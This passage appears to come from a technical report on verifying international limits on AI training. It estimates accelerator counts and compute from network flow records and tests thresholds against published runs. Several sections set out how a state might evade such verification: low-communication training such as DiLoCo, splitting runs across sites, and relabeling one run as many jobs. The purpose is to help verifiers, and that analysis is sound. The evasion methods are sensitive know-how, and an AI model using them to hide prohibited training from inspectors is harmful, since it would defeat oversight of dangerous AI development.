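**accelerators = tensor degree × pipeline degree × data degree**

where each degree is the number of accelerators in one group of that type. The verifier doesn't need to know all three. If every complete data-parallel ring in the sample has eight members, the job has eight copies of the model. The copies normally use the same number of accelerators each, so the total must be a multiple of eight.

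| Evidence | Possible counts |
|---|---|
| Active cards and whole servers | 500 to 528 |
| Sixteen cards belong to another job | 500 to 512 |
| Eight equal copies of the model | 504 or 512 |
| Usual job sizes | Probably 512 |

Expert parallelism usually adds no further factor, because engineers spread the experts over accelerators that the other degrees already include.

The last row relies on users' habits. On Alibaba's cloud, Liu and colleagues found that job sizes cluster at a limited set of values, such as 128, 512 and 1,024, and are often multiples of eight. Most of the containers had eight network cards, and 8.9% had four. The common sizes also include 720, 1,800 and 2,000, which are not powers of two.

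These regularities exist because ordinary users want to divide their models evenly and use all the hardware they pay for, but an operator hiding a run may accept some waste. If an agreement flagged jobs above 1,000 accelerators, the operator could use 992 and lose only 3% of the capacity of a 1,024-accelerator job. It could also choose an uneven layout in which many cards send no traffic. The upper bound holds regardless of these choices, provided the wiring map is accurate and the taps cover every network. A verifier should therefore use the upper bound to clear a job as small enough, and the lower bound to allege that it is too large.

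### Why traffic volume can't give the count

Measuring how much each accelerator sends is a poor substitute for finding all the endpoints, because a member of a ring all-reduce with S bytes of gradients always sends less than 2S bytes, however large the ring is. Members of a ring of 512 and a ring of 1,024 send amounts that differ by only 0.1%, which is far too little to detect from sampled packets, and the verifier may not know S.

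*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) shows that traffic per accelerator also levels off as the group grows when each accelerator stores only a slice of the model. Expert-parallel traffic has a ceiling too, because each token goes only to the few accelerators that hold its chosen experts, however many are in the group. Tensor-parallel traffic per accelerator keeps growing with the group if each accelerator's share of the text stays the same, but most of it stays inside servers, where the taps don't capture it.

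The number of messages can be more informative than their total size. In a simple ring, each member sends 2(N − 1) messages of S/N bytes. If a member sends 126 messages of 16 MB, then N is 126/2 + 1 = 64, and S is 1,024 MB. However, training software often splits the gradients into several buckets and runs a separate all-reduce for each. With ten equal buckets, the same member would send 1,260 messages of 1.6 MB. A verifier who mistook them for a single all-reduce would count 631 accelerators instead of 64.

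Engineers also change bucket sizes for ordinary reasons. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a language model from a publicly funded Swiss research program, describes adjusting them to replace many small collectives with fewer, larger ones, which sped up training. Message counts are therefore better used to check an endpoint count than to replace it.

### From accelerators to operations

Many proposed rules limit the total computation in a training run. A verifier can estimate it from the number of accelerators:

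**operations = accelerators × peak speed × utilization × time**

Peak speed is the most operations an accelerator can perform per second, and utilization is the share of that peak that training achieves. The same formula appears in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which helps developers work out which parts of the EU's AI Act apply to them. The Commission expects developers' estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

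The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22 operations and ban training above 10^24. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models, including those that predate the agreement. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty adds that by 2025 about 30 models had exceeded 10^25, starting with GPT-4.

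Here is how long H100s would take to reach each threshold at 40% utilization, with a peak of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

| H100s | 10^22 (monitored) | 10^23 (limit for existing models) | 10^24 (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 128 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 7.5 months |
| 1,024 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 16,384 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours | 1.8 days |

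Sixteen H100s is also the most computing capacity that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, assuming 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed relative to 16-bit. Using 8-bit numbers would not help a developer stay under a threshold, because the treaty counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

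A verifier who doesn't trust any estimate of utilization can assume 100%, which no job can exceed. Sixteen H100s would then need at least two years to reach 10^24 operations with 16-bit arithmetic, or at least one year with 8-bit.

### Checking the formula against a published run

The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers estimate that this took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and about 6 million accelerator-hours. The accelerators were Nvidia GH200s, which belong to the same generation as the H100. If their peak speed is also 990 trillion operations per second, they could have performed 2.14 × 10^25 operations in that time, so their utilization was about 32%. A verifier who assumed 40% would have estimated 8.6 × 10^24 operations, which is 27% too high.

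Using calendar time would have caused a larger error. At the speed the team reports for 4,096 accelerators, training would take 59 days without interruptions, but the team considers 90 days realistic after allowing for overheads. A verifier who multiplied 4,096 accelerators by 90 days at 40% utilization would get 1.26 × 10^25 operations, almost twice the true figure. It is better to count only the hours in which the traffic shows training steps.

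Published training durations need the same care, because sources can disagree. LLMPrism says that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, while Liu and colleagues say the training took over three months. The two figures may cover different parts of the run. At 40% utilization, 54 days implies 3 × 10^25 operations, and over three months implies at least 5 × 10^25.

Counting training steps provides a separate check. Flow records can show steps but not tokens, so the token count also requires the number of tokens per step. If the operator declares 16.8 million, the amount the Apertus team used in its tests on 4,096 accelerators, then 893,000 steps make 15 trillion tokens. For many language models, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations for Apertus, within 7% of the team's estimate. This check is weak because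 the parameter count and the tokens per step both come from the operator.

### How errors combine

Because the formula multiplies its terms, errors in the same direction compound. If the count is 10% too high and the utilization 30% too high, the estimate is 43% too high.

The type of accelerator can matter much more than a small error in the count. Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with two trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300 accelerators at 13 × 10^18 operations per second, a rate that would reach 10^24 operations in about 21 hours. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports 2 × 10^18 operations per second on the same number of accelerators, which would take almost six days. A verifier who assumed that both systems used H100s at 40% utilization would estimate 4.9 × 10^18 for each, which is too low by a factor of 2.7 for the GB300 system and too high by a factor of 2.4 for the *BaGuaLu-2* system.

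Manufacturers' specifications can also mislead. NVIDIA lists a rack of 72 GB200s at 360 × 10^15 operations per second, but this assumes sparse arithmetic, which skips some of the numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves the figure for ordinary arithmetic, which works out to 2.5 × 10^15 per accelerator, still about 2.5 times the speed of an H100.

Utilization also varies widely:

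- BaGuaLu-2 averaged 32.9% in tests on 128 to 12,288 accelerators.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training and 18% once slow periods after restarts are included.
- *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 5.5 × 10^22 operations from about 235,000 hours on A100s. That is about 22% of the 300 trillion operations per second that the Commission assumes for an A100. The Commission's example also assumes 50% utilization, which would more than double the estimate for this model.

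Utilization normally measures useful progress, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains, so it leaves out calculations that accelerators repeat to save memory. A job that repeats its entire forward pass performs about a third more operations than one that doesn't. The Commission lets developers leave out these repeated operations. The draft treaty refers to "total operations," which could include them, so an agreement would need to specify whether they count.

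If the job with 500 to 512 accelerators runs for 30 days, and the verifier knows only that they are H100s or GB200s at 20% to 45% utilization, the total is between 2.6 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24 operations. The verifier couldn't tell whether the job had exceeded the treaty's limit. If an inspector confirmed that the accelerators were all H100s, the upper figure would fall to 5.9 × 10^23, safely below the limit. Determining whether the 12 uncertain accelerators belonged to the job would change the result by only 2%.

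### Job size and cluster extent

A job's size is the number of accelerators working on it, while the cluster's extent also includes those that could join them. Apertus was trained on 2,048 to 4,096 accelerators at a time. These were in a software-defined partition of about 1,500 servers, each with four accelerators. The network of the whole Alps supercomputer connected 10,752 accelerators. A verifier estimating how large the next job could be should start from 10,752, because an operator can enlarge a partition without changing the cabling.

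Tracing the cables gives an upper bound on the extent, which remains valid only until someone changes the wiring. If the verifier doesn't yet have a trustworthy wiring map, it can build up a lower bound by combining the jobs it observes over several weeks. For example:

| Week | Servers in the job | Accelerators in the job | Largest linked group so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 512 | 512 |
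| 2 | 57–120 | 512 | 960 |
| 3 | 201–264 | 512 | 960 |
| 4 | 113–128 and 201–248 | 512 | 1,536 |

No job uses more than 512 accelerators. But the second job shares eight servers with the first, so a chain of working links joins all 120 servers. The fourth job connects that group to the servers from week 3. By the end of the month, the verifier knows that the network links at least 1,536 accelerators.

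How quickly this lower bound rises depends on how the operator places jobs. If the cluster has 4,608 accelerators and each job uses a random 512 of them (one-ninth), ten jobs would leave 31% of the accelerators unseen on average, and twenty would leave 9%. Schedulers usually pack jobs together, so in practice the lower bound would probably rise more slowly. An operator could also keep part of the cluster idle for as long as inspectors were watching, so the cabling matters even after months of observation.

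Some traffic that makes it harder to separate jobs, such as health checks, helps measure the extent of the cluster. A single successful health check proves that a path exists between two servers, even if they have never worked on the same job. It doesn't prove that the path is fast enough for training, so the verifier still has to check the capacity of the links.

### Spares, failures and jobs that change size

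The set of accelerators in a long run changes over time. The Apertus team expected a failure every few hours and kept spare servers ready. The scheduler limited each job to 48 hours, so the team had each job queue the next one. A 90-day run would therefore appear in the scheduler log as at least 45 jobs.

Suppose one server needed replacing every four hours. Over 90 days there would be 540 replacements, so most of the partition's 1,500 servers could appear in the traffic at some point, even if the run never used more than 1,024 at once. A verifier who counted every accelerator that appeared might report nearly 6,000 instead of 4,096. The verifier should count the accelerators in short windows and add up the accelerator-hours. The Commission similarly advises developers to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of accelerators and then add the results.

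Multiplying the largest accelerator count by the total time can also overestimate the computation. One phase of EngGPT2's training used up to 512 accelerators and lasted about 20 hours. Using all 512 throughout would have taken about 10,000 accelerator-hours, but *EngGPT2* reports only about 2,000.

Spare and broken accelerators don't count toward a job's size, but they may count toward the cluster's extent. On Alibaba's cloud, Liu and colleagues' system automatically keeps new jobs off faulty hardware until engineers fix it, so working accelerators could be missing from the traffic for some time. The draft treaty would treat broken and surplus chips as functional until inspectors certified their destruction. A verifier would have to find these chips by counting the hardware.

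Reserved accelerator time is also a poor measure of the computation that went into a model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's successor, lists about 2 million accelerator-hours of main training runs, but the project received an allocation of 9 million. The smaller figure leaves out fine-tuning, evaluations, experiments and idle reservations. Some of that work, such as fine-tuning, would count toward a limit on training, while idle time would not. Traffic could help identify the idle periods, but the verifier would need the project's records to decide which of the other jobs contributed to the final model.

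## Telling one large run from many small permitted jobs

A site with 8,192 accelerators could be running one forbidden training job or 64 permitted jobs of 128 accelerators each. The case that flow records can tell these apart rests on five premises:

1. A prohibited run needs many accelerators at once.
2. Those accelerators have to exchange updates to the model.
3. The exchange crosses links that the verifier observes.
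4. It stands out from the traffic of permitted work.
5. Independent jobs produce nothing like it.

If all five premises hold, the forbidden job appears as one large group joined by heavy, repeated traffic, and the permitted jobs appear as 64 separate groups. But the premises mostly describe how companies train large models when they have no reason to hide it, and a state breaking a treaty might train differently. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade verification, so a technique that companies avoid because it is 20% slower could still appeal to a state.

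### Many accelerators, exchanging updates, on observed links

The number of accelerators a run needs depends on how long the developer will wait. At 40% utilization, about 1,600 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in six months, while about 270 could do it in three years. A model that takes three years to train would probably be out of date when finished, which limits how far a developer can stretch a run. But the first premise gets weaker as the legal limit falls. As calculated earlier, 128 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 7.5 months, and a company might use that many just to run one copy of a large chatbot. Scher and Thiergart expect better algorithms to make dangerous training possible with less and less computation, which would push legal limits down.

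The need to exchange updates is the most secure of the five premises. Groups of accelerators that never exchange anything are training separate models. A developer could try to combine those models afterward, but according to Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for monitoring data centers, no published way of doing this matches the quality of one large model trained as a whole. The premise does not cover how often the groups must exchange updates, which matters a great deal.

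Taps can miss an exchange that stays inside one rack or uses the front-end network. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a state could divide a run among several data centers that each look harmless. Updates would then have to travel over links leaving each building, which are cheap to tap, but the verifier would need to compare records from all the sites to recognize the exchange.

Taps don't help at a site the verifier doesn't know about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) deliberately and pessimistically assumes that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training at one, and concludes that verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones. But dividing a run among very small sites gives more people the chance to report it. MIRI estimates that a secret network of sites below its treaty's registration limit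 would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians.

### Low-communication training

The best-known way for groups to train one model while rarely exchanging updates is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on different text for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
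3. Each group calculates how far every parameter has moved since the start.
4. The groups average these changes, apply the average to the starting model, and begin again from the result.

For example, suppose a parameter starts at 5.0, and after 500 steps it is 5.4 in one group and 5.2 in the other. The changes of 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.3, so in the simplest version both groups continue from 5.3. The update contains as much data as one ordinary set of gradients, but the groups send it once every 500 steps instead of every step.

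Suppose the update is 140 GB, the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, and each training step takes ten seconds. Each group sends one update and receives one at every exchange:

| | Exchange every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time between exchanges | 10 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Average traffic from each group | 14 GB per second | 28 MB per second |
| One-minute windows that include an exchange | All | About 1.3% |

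Developers can also compress the update. CocktailSGD (2023) made gradients 117 times smaller without harming the result, but only when fine-tuning. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) represents each number in the update with as few as four bits and sends the update while the accelerators keep computing. SWARM instead puts different layers of the model in different places and passes activations between them, so no group has to hold the whole model.

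The published tests mostly involve small models. Scher and Thiergart report that DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges, roughly matched ordinary training on a 150-million-parameter model. At 1.1 billion parameters, it did slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse again with 500. Another team trained a 7-billion-parameter model in a similar way but did not compare it with ordinary training using the same amount of computation.

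Lucid Computing puts the largest public runs of this type at about 10 billion parameters, citing INTELLECT-1, which reduced data-parallel traffic about 400-fold. That figure comes from an AI-generated appendix, and newer runs may be larger. Even if it is accurate, a verifier would be unwise to treat it as a ceiling, because a state could be ahead of the published research. Harack and colleagues' assumption is a safer basis for planning.

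### How long a verifier has to watch

Let T be the time from the start of one exchange to the start of the next, and d the time an exchange lasts. A recording of length w that starts at a random moment includes at least part of an exchange with probability

**(w + d)/T**

up to a maximum of 1. In the example, T is 5,000 seconds. Sending 140 GB over a single 400 Gbit/s link takes 2.8 seconds, and a large group with many links would be faster. A one-minute recording therefore has a 1.3% chance of including any of the exchange, so LLMPrism's one-minute method would almost always report the groups in this run as separate jobs.

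To be certain of recording k complete exchanges, the verifier needs a window of

**w = kT + d**

One exchange takes 83 minutes. A single large transfer could have many innocent explanations, so the verifier might want to see three exchanges, which are enough to check that the gaps between them are equal. Three exchanges take 4 hours and 10 minutes.

The verifier won't know T in advance, but a 24-hour window would catch at least one exchange if the groups worked alone for up to about 8,600 ten-second steps, 17 times as many as in the example. The 1.1-billion-parameter model was already doing worse at 500 steps, so a day probably leaves a good margin with the methods published so far.

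The verifier first identifies groups in short windows, then uses the full day of records to find transfers between them, since a single graph of the whole day would merge separate jobs. Adding up the traffic on all links between two groups is especially important here. If each group has 1,024 accelerators and the update is spread evenly among them, each accelerator sends only 137 MB. Sampling 1 packet in 32,768 would yield about one copied packet per accelerator, which is easy to overlook, but about 1,040 from the whole group.

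Streaming methods replace the burst with a steady, low-rate flow. Four-bit numbers shrink the 140 GB update to 35 GB, and sending it evenly over 83 minutes takes only 7 MB per second. Every one-minute window then includes some of the exchange, but the same sampling rate would yield only about three sampled packets a minute, which could pass for background traffic. Over a day, the total would be 605 GB and about 4,500 sampled packets. The verifier therefore still needs a long window, this time to show that the small flow adds up to a large amount of traffic.

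A longer run gives a verifier more chances to detect it. A 90-day run that exchanges updates every 83 minutes makes about 1,555 exchanges. A verifier who recorded a random 1% of the minutes would catch about 16 exchanges, and the chance of missing them all would be less than one in a million. Cankaya similarly argues that random checks can strongly deter secret violations in general, even if each check is unlikely to find anything, because a cheater has to avoid detection every time.

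### An experiment with four accelerators

In July 2026, MIRI published an experiment in which Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between two servers over an ordinary 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. Each server had two Nvidia A100 accelerators. They tested whether a limit on traffic between servers could block training while allowing a company to serve its users.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. Both runs used a form of data parallelism that stores only a slice of the model on each accelerator. They also tested inference (running a finished model to answer requests) with models that produce text, images and short videos. They then trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, set to exchange updates every 500 steps.

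| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 KB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second |

One of the paper's charts shows average training traffic of about 1 GB per second, the figure quoted earlier, but the gap between training and text inference is very large whichever figure is used.

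DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still at least 15,000 times the average for text inference and easily exceeded an alarm threshold of 1 MB per second. That alarm could miss a short burst because Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software took a reading only every 15 seconds and mostly reported five-minute averages, so they set a second alarm for any hour in which the total passed 2 GB.

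If the DiLoCo figures are also five-minute averages, each burst represents 45 to 60 GB, probably sent in a few seconds at a much higher speed. That size is plausible for an exchange of 8 billion parameters, which take up 32 GB in each direction at 32-bit precision. The total of 100 GB would then be only about two exchanges. The experiment shows that an exchange is easy to see while it is happening, but gives little evidence of how regular the exchanges would look over weeks.

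Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many other limitations:

- Four accelerators are far fewer than a production cluster has, and the links inside each server were about 20 times slower than usual.
- The models were small and used few kinds of parallelism.
- The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify its readings.
- It covered only the main network card and the links inside the server, not every possible channel.
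- The tests left out reinforcement learning, training that adjusts only a small fraction of the parameters, everyday research experiments, and non-AI work such as weather simulation.
- They tried only a basic version of DiLoCo, and a more advanced method might need much less traffic.

The text model also ran on a single server, so the test provides little evidence about traffic when one copy of a model is spread over many servers, as it often is in production. This gap matters most for a verifier trying to tell large training runs from permitted work.

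### Permitted work that looks like a large job

A very large model may need dozens or hundreds of accelerators just to answer questions. These accelerators use tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, as they would in training, and exchange data constantly. On a traffic graph, the group appears as one large component with heavy traffic, so the traffic inside a permitted job can resemble that of a prohibited run.

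It holds up much better between groups. Suppose a company runs 64 copies of a chatbot on 128 accelerators each. The copies answer different users, so none of them needs anything from the others. If the same 64 groups were training one model, they would have to combine gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained in groups of 128 H100s:

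- The gradients take up about 812 GB at 16-bit precision, and each step took 6.2 seconds, so each group would have to send and receive about 131 GB per second.
- When reading users' text, the same group would receive at most about 85 KB per second, allowing 17 bits per token.

In the Llama example, the training traffic is about 1.5 million times the inference traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rougher estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, gives a ratio of about 100,000. Both calculations assume ordinary training. If the groups in the Llama example exchanged updates 100 times less often and made them 100 times smaller, the training traffic would fall to about 13 MB per second, or 150 times the inference traffic.

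Other kinds of inference can involve as much traffic as low-communication training. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack of 72 newer accelerators handling many images might receive 30 to 60 MB per second, more than the 13 MB per second for low-communication training. A verifier who measured only the amount of traffic into and out of each group could therefore confuse the two. Flow records are more useful because they also identify the other end of each transfer. The images come from users, usually through a server that distributes requests, while the training updates go to other groups of accelerators.

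Some inference traffic passes between groups or through shared machines. A server that distributes requests would join all 64 groups into one component, as a shared storage server would, unless the verifier removed it from the graph. Loading a model can also produce a burst as large as a training update, but a group loading a model mostly receives data, while a group exchanging updates both sends and receives it. Some systems also move stored conversations between servers to avoid repeating work, and the July 2026 experiment did not test such systems.

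The lower the legal limit on job size, the more trouble inference causes. If an agreement restricts jobs above 5,000 accelerators, a group of 128 serving a chatbot is far too small to be confused with a prohibited run. But the graph alone can't distinguish a permitted chatbot from a prohibited run if the limit is 100. The gap between chatbot groups and the limit could also shrink, since larger models may need larger groups.

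Permitted work can also be one large job by any definition. A weather simulation on 2,000 accelerators could exchange data as regularly as a training run. Flow records would correctly show a single job on 2,000 accelerators, and the verifier would need other evidence to show that the job was not training a model.

Baker and colleagues argue that the line between training and inference is too coarse for most of the rules they consider. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Producing that text is inference and needs little communication, but it may be a growing part of the work behind a new model. As with reinforcement learning, many apparently independent groups could be contributing to one training effort, and taps might show only some text files moving to storage.

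### When one state controls every job

The most serious objection to counting accelerators per job is that one party may control all the jobs and decide how to divide them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which considers how cloud companies could help regulate their customers, suggests that the simplest way to classify a customer's work might be by the number and type of accelerators the customer can use. Within one country this is a sensible first filter, since the cloud company usually has no reason to help a customer disguise a large run.

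A rival state's government might control both the cloud company and all its customers. The 64 customers renting 128 accelerators each could all be working on one government project. Customer accounts, job names and declared job sizes would then be useless as evidence, because the government could have created all of them.

This objection mainly casts doubt on the premises that a prohibited run stands out and that seemingly separate permitted jobs are independent. A party that runs every job in the building also decides what normal traffic looks like there. If that party can choose where the data travels, the premise that the exchange crosses observed links is also in doubt. The objection does not affect the premises that the run needs many accelerators and that they must exchange updates.

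Relabeling a run is therefore different from dividing it. If the government divides the run into 64 jobs that exchange nothing, it gets 64 small models, which the agreement permits. If it only relabels the run as 64 jobs, complete flow records will still include the traffic between them, just as they would with false JobIDs. The objection is close to decisive against rules that rely on declared job sizes, but much weaker against a verifier with taps on every link between groups.

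It regains much of its force when jobs that really depend on each other exchange little traffic, as in low-communication training or generating training text. In those cases the verifier might detect the exchange but struggle to show what it was, particularly if the same government could plausibly explain it.

### Capping the traffic between groups

An agreement could impose boundaries between jobs instead of leaving inspectors to infer them. Inspectors would divide the accelerators into groups with fast internal links and restrict the links between groups so severely that the groups could not train together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart trace this idea to a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues, who called such a group a "fixed set."

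The main advantage of a cap is that it doesn't depend on the operator's account of its work. If the cap is real, the groups can't exchange updates quickly, whatever the operator calls its jobs. A cap also reveals very little about what the accelerators are doing, so states may accept it more easily. Scher and Thiergart think operators could build the necessary equipment in under two years, with cameras and physical inspections to confirm that no other links exist. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo has already built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit the traffic of individual trays of accelerators.

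Proposals for the cap itself vary a lot. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 Mbit/s for each group of 128 H100s, which they calculate would slow low-communication training of Llama 3.1 405B about 100-fold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used 1 MB per second for each two-accelerator server. Lucid Computing suggests 1 Gbit/s for each rack of 72 accelerators, averaged over a minute, so that the rack can handle images. Here is how long each cap would take to let through the 140 GB update from the earlier example, which the groups need to exchange every 83 minutes:

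| Cap on each group | Full update | Update compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3.1 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 39 hours | 23 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 11 seconds |

The strictest cap would make training with the full update impractically slow, but the loosest would barely slow it. If developers could compress the update 100-fold without harming the model, even the strictest cap would only double or triple the training time. Scher and Thiergart calculated a much larger slowdown, 100-fold, mainly because their model is about six times the size of this one and exchanges updates five times as often. Nobody seems to have shown that such strong compression works with 500 steps between exchanges when training a large model from scratch. Still, a cap that makes it impractical to train one size of model may not do so for a smaller one.

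Caps are more effective against models too large to fit in one group. Lucid Computing considers a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for the largest current models. One copy of the model and its optimizer state would fill about 36 racks. The racks would have to exchange activations for every piece of text, so they could not work alone for 500 steps. Lucid Computing estimates that a 1 Gbit/s cap, combined with a server that sends incoming requests to racks at random, would make training take at least 350 times as long. Nobody has built or attacked this design, and the estimate comes from the same AI-generated appendix as Lucid Computing's figure for the largest DiLoCo runs.

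Lucid Computing also says that the design would prevent smaller models from training efficiently across several racks. The table shows that the cap alone would not do this. A cap loose enough to allow a busy image service would also allow low-communication training of a medium-sized model.

Splitting a model into stages, with one stage in each group, would not get around a strict bandwidth cap. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 groups training a very deep model this way. With a cap of 1 Mbit/s, the activations for only 12.5 tokens could pass between stages each second. Even if the activations were 100 times smaller, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

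A cap slows or prevents some permitted work. At 1 Mbit/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a group would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly allowing fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone would have to check what passed through then. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first placing the model on a server that the verifier trusts. In Lucid Computing's design, the racks could only answer requests, so a company could no longer use them for research or ordinary training, and web searches would have to run on other machines.

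Harack and colleagues conclude that limits on how operators connect their hardware can make very large models slower and more expensive to train, but can't ban them. They also point out that such limits are hard to adjust if better algorithms make smaller models dangerous. The limits would therefore suit an agreement that halts large training runs for a few years better than one that allows companies to keep training models up to a certain size. Flow records are still useful under these limits because they can reveal a link that the limits don't cover or a small exchange that recurs for months.

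### Comparing traffic with declared jobs

A verifier can learn more from traffic if the operator first declares what each accelerator is doing, because checking traffic against a declaration is easier than interpreting it alone. If the operator declares 64 copies of a chatbot, the verifier can predict heavy traffic within the group of accelerators running each copy and almost none between groups. A 140 GB exchange between groups every 83 minutes would contradict that declaration, even if the verifier couldn't prove that the exchange came from training.

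Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make the prediction more accurate. An inspector would briefly examine the code while the operator ran an approved job, and record the job's network traffic and power use. Afterward, the inspector would need only to check that the readings stayed close to this baseline. The operator would have to allow another look at the code after any major change. A weakness of this method is that the inspector must be sure the code shown is the code that is running.

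Cankaya proposes hashing the traffic, as described earlier for a data center's outside links, and having the operator list what each stretch contained, such as the answer to a particular request. The verifier picks random entries from the list, and a secure facility checks whether the original data matches both the hash and the description. This could show what a suspicious exchange between two groups contained, which addresses and byte counts can't.

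The verifier can also add up the accelerator-hours in the jobs it has confirmed and check whether enough remain for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart call this *compute accounting*. Suppose the 8,192 accelerators are H100s and the verifier has confirmed 95% of their time over a 30-day month. That leaves about 295,000 accelerator-hours, enough for 4.2 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilization, or slightly more than 10^24 at 100%, so the verifier could not quite rule out a run above the draft treaty's limit. To rule one out over a full year without assuming anything about utilization, it would have to confirm about 99.6% of the time.

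That standard is very demanding, and confirmed jobs can also leave some compute unaccounted for. A job that needs 10^25 operations might perform 1.5 × 10^25 if it uses the repeated calculations described earlier. If the verifier allows for the larger number but the job performs only the smaller one, the remaining 0.5 × 10^25 operations could be used for something else.

Traffic records can make the standard easier to meet, because leftover time matters only if the accelerators could have combined it in one run. Suppose the unconfirmed 5% is divided equally among 64 groups, and complete flow records show that the groups exchanged no substantial amount of data all year. Even at 100% utilization, each group could have performed at most about 2 × 10^23 operations in its share of that time, a fifth of the limit. If the records instead show regular exchanges between the groups, the verifier has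 to treat the leftover time as one total and ask the operator what the exchanges were for.

Cankaya warns that the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the verifier's own software. False alarms could destroy the agreement if every mismatch counts as a violation, but the checks won't deter cheating if the operator can blame every mismatch on a fault. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides test the system for typical false alarms in advance and agree on a series of increasingly detailed investigations. For an unexplained exchange between groups, these might begin with a request for the job's logs and end with the secure facility examining the data itself.
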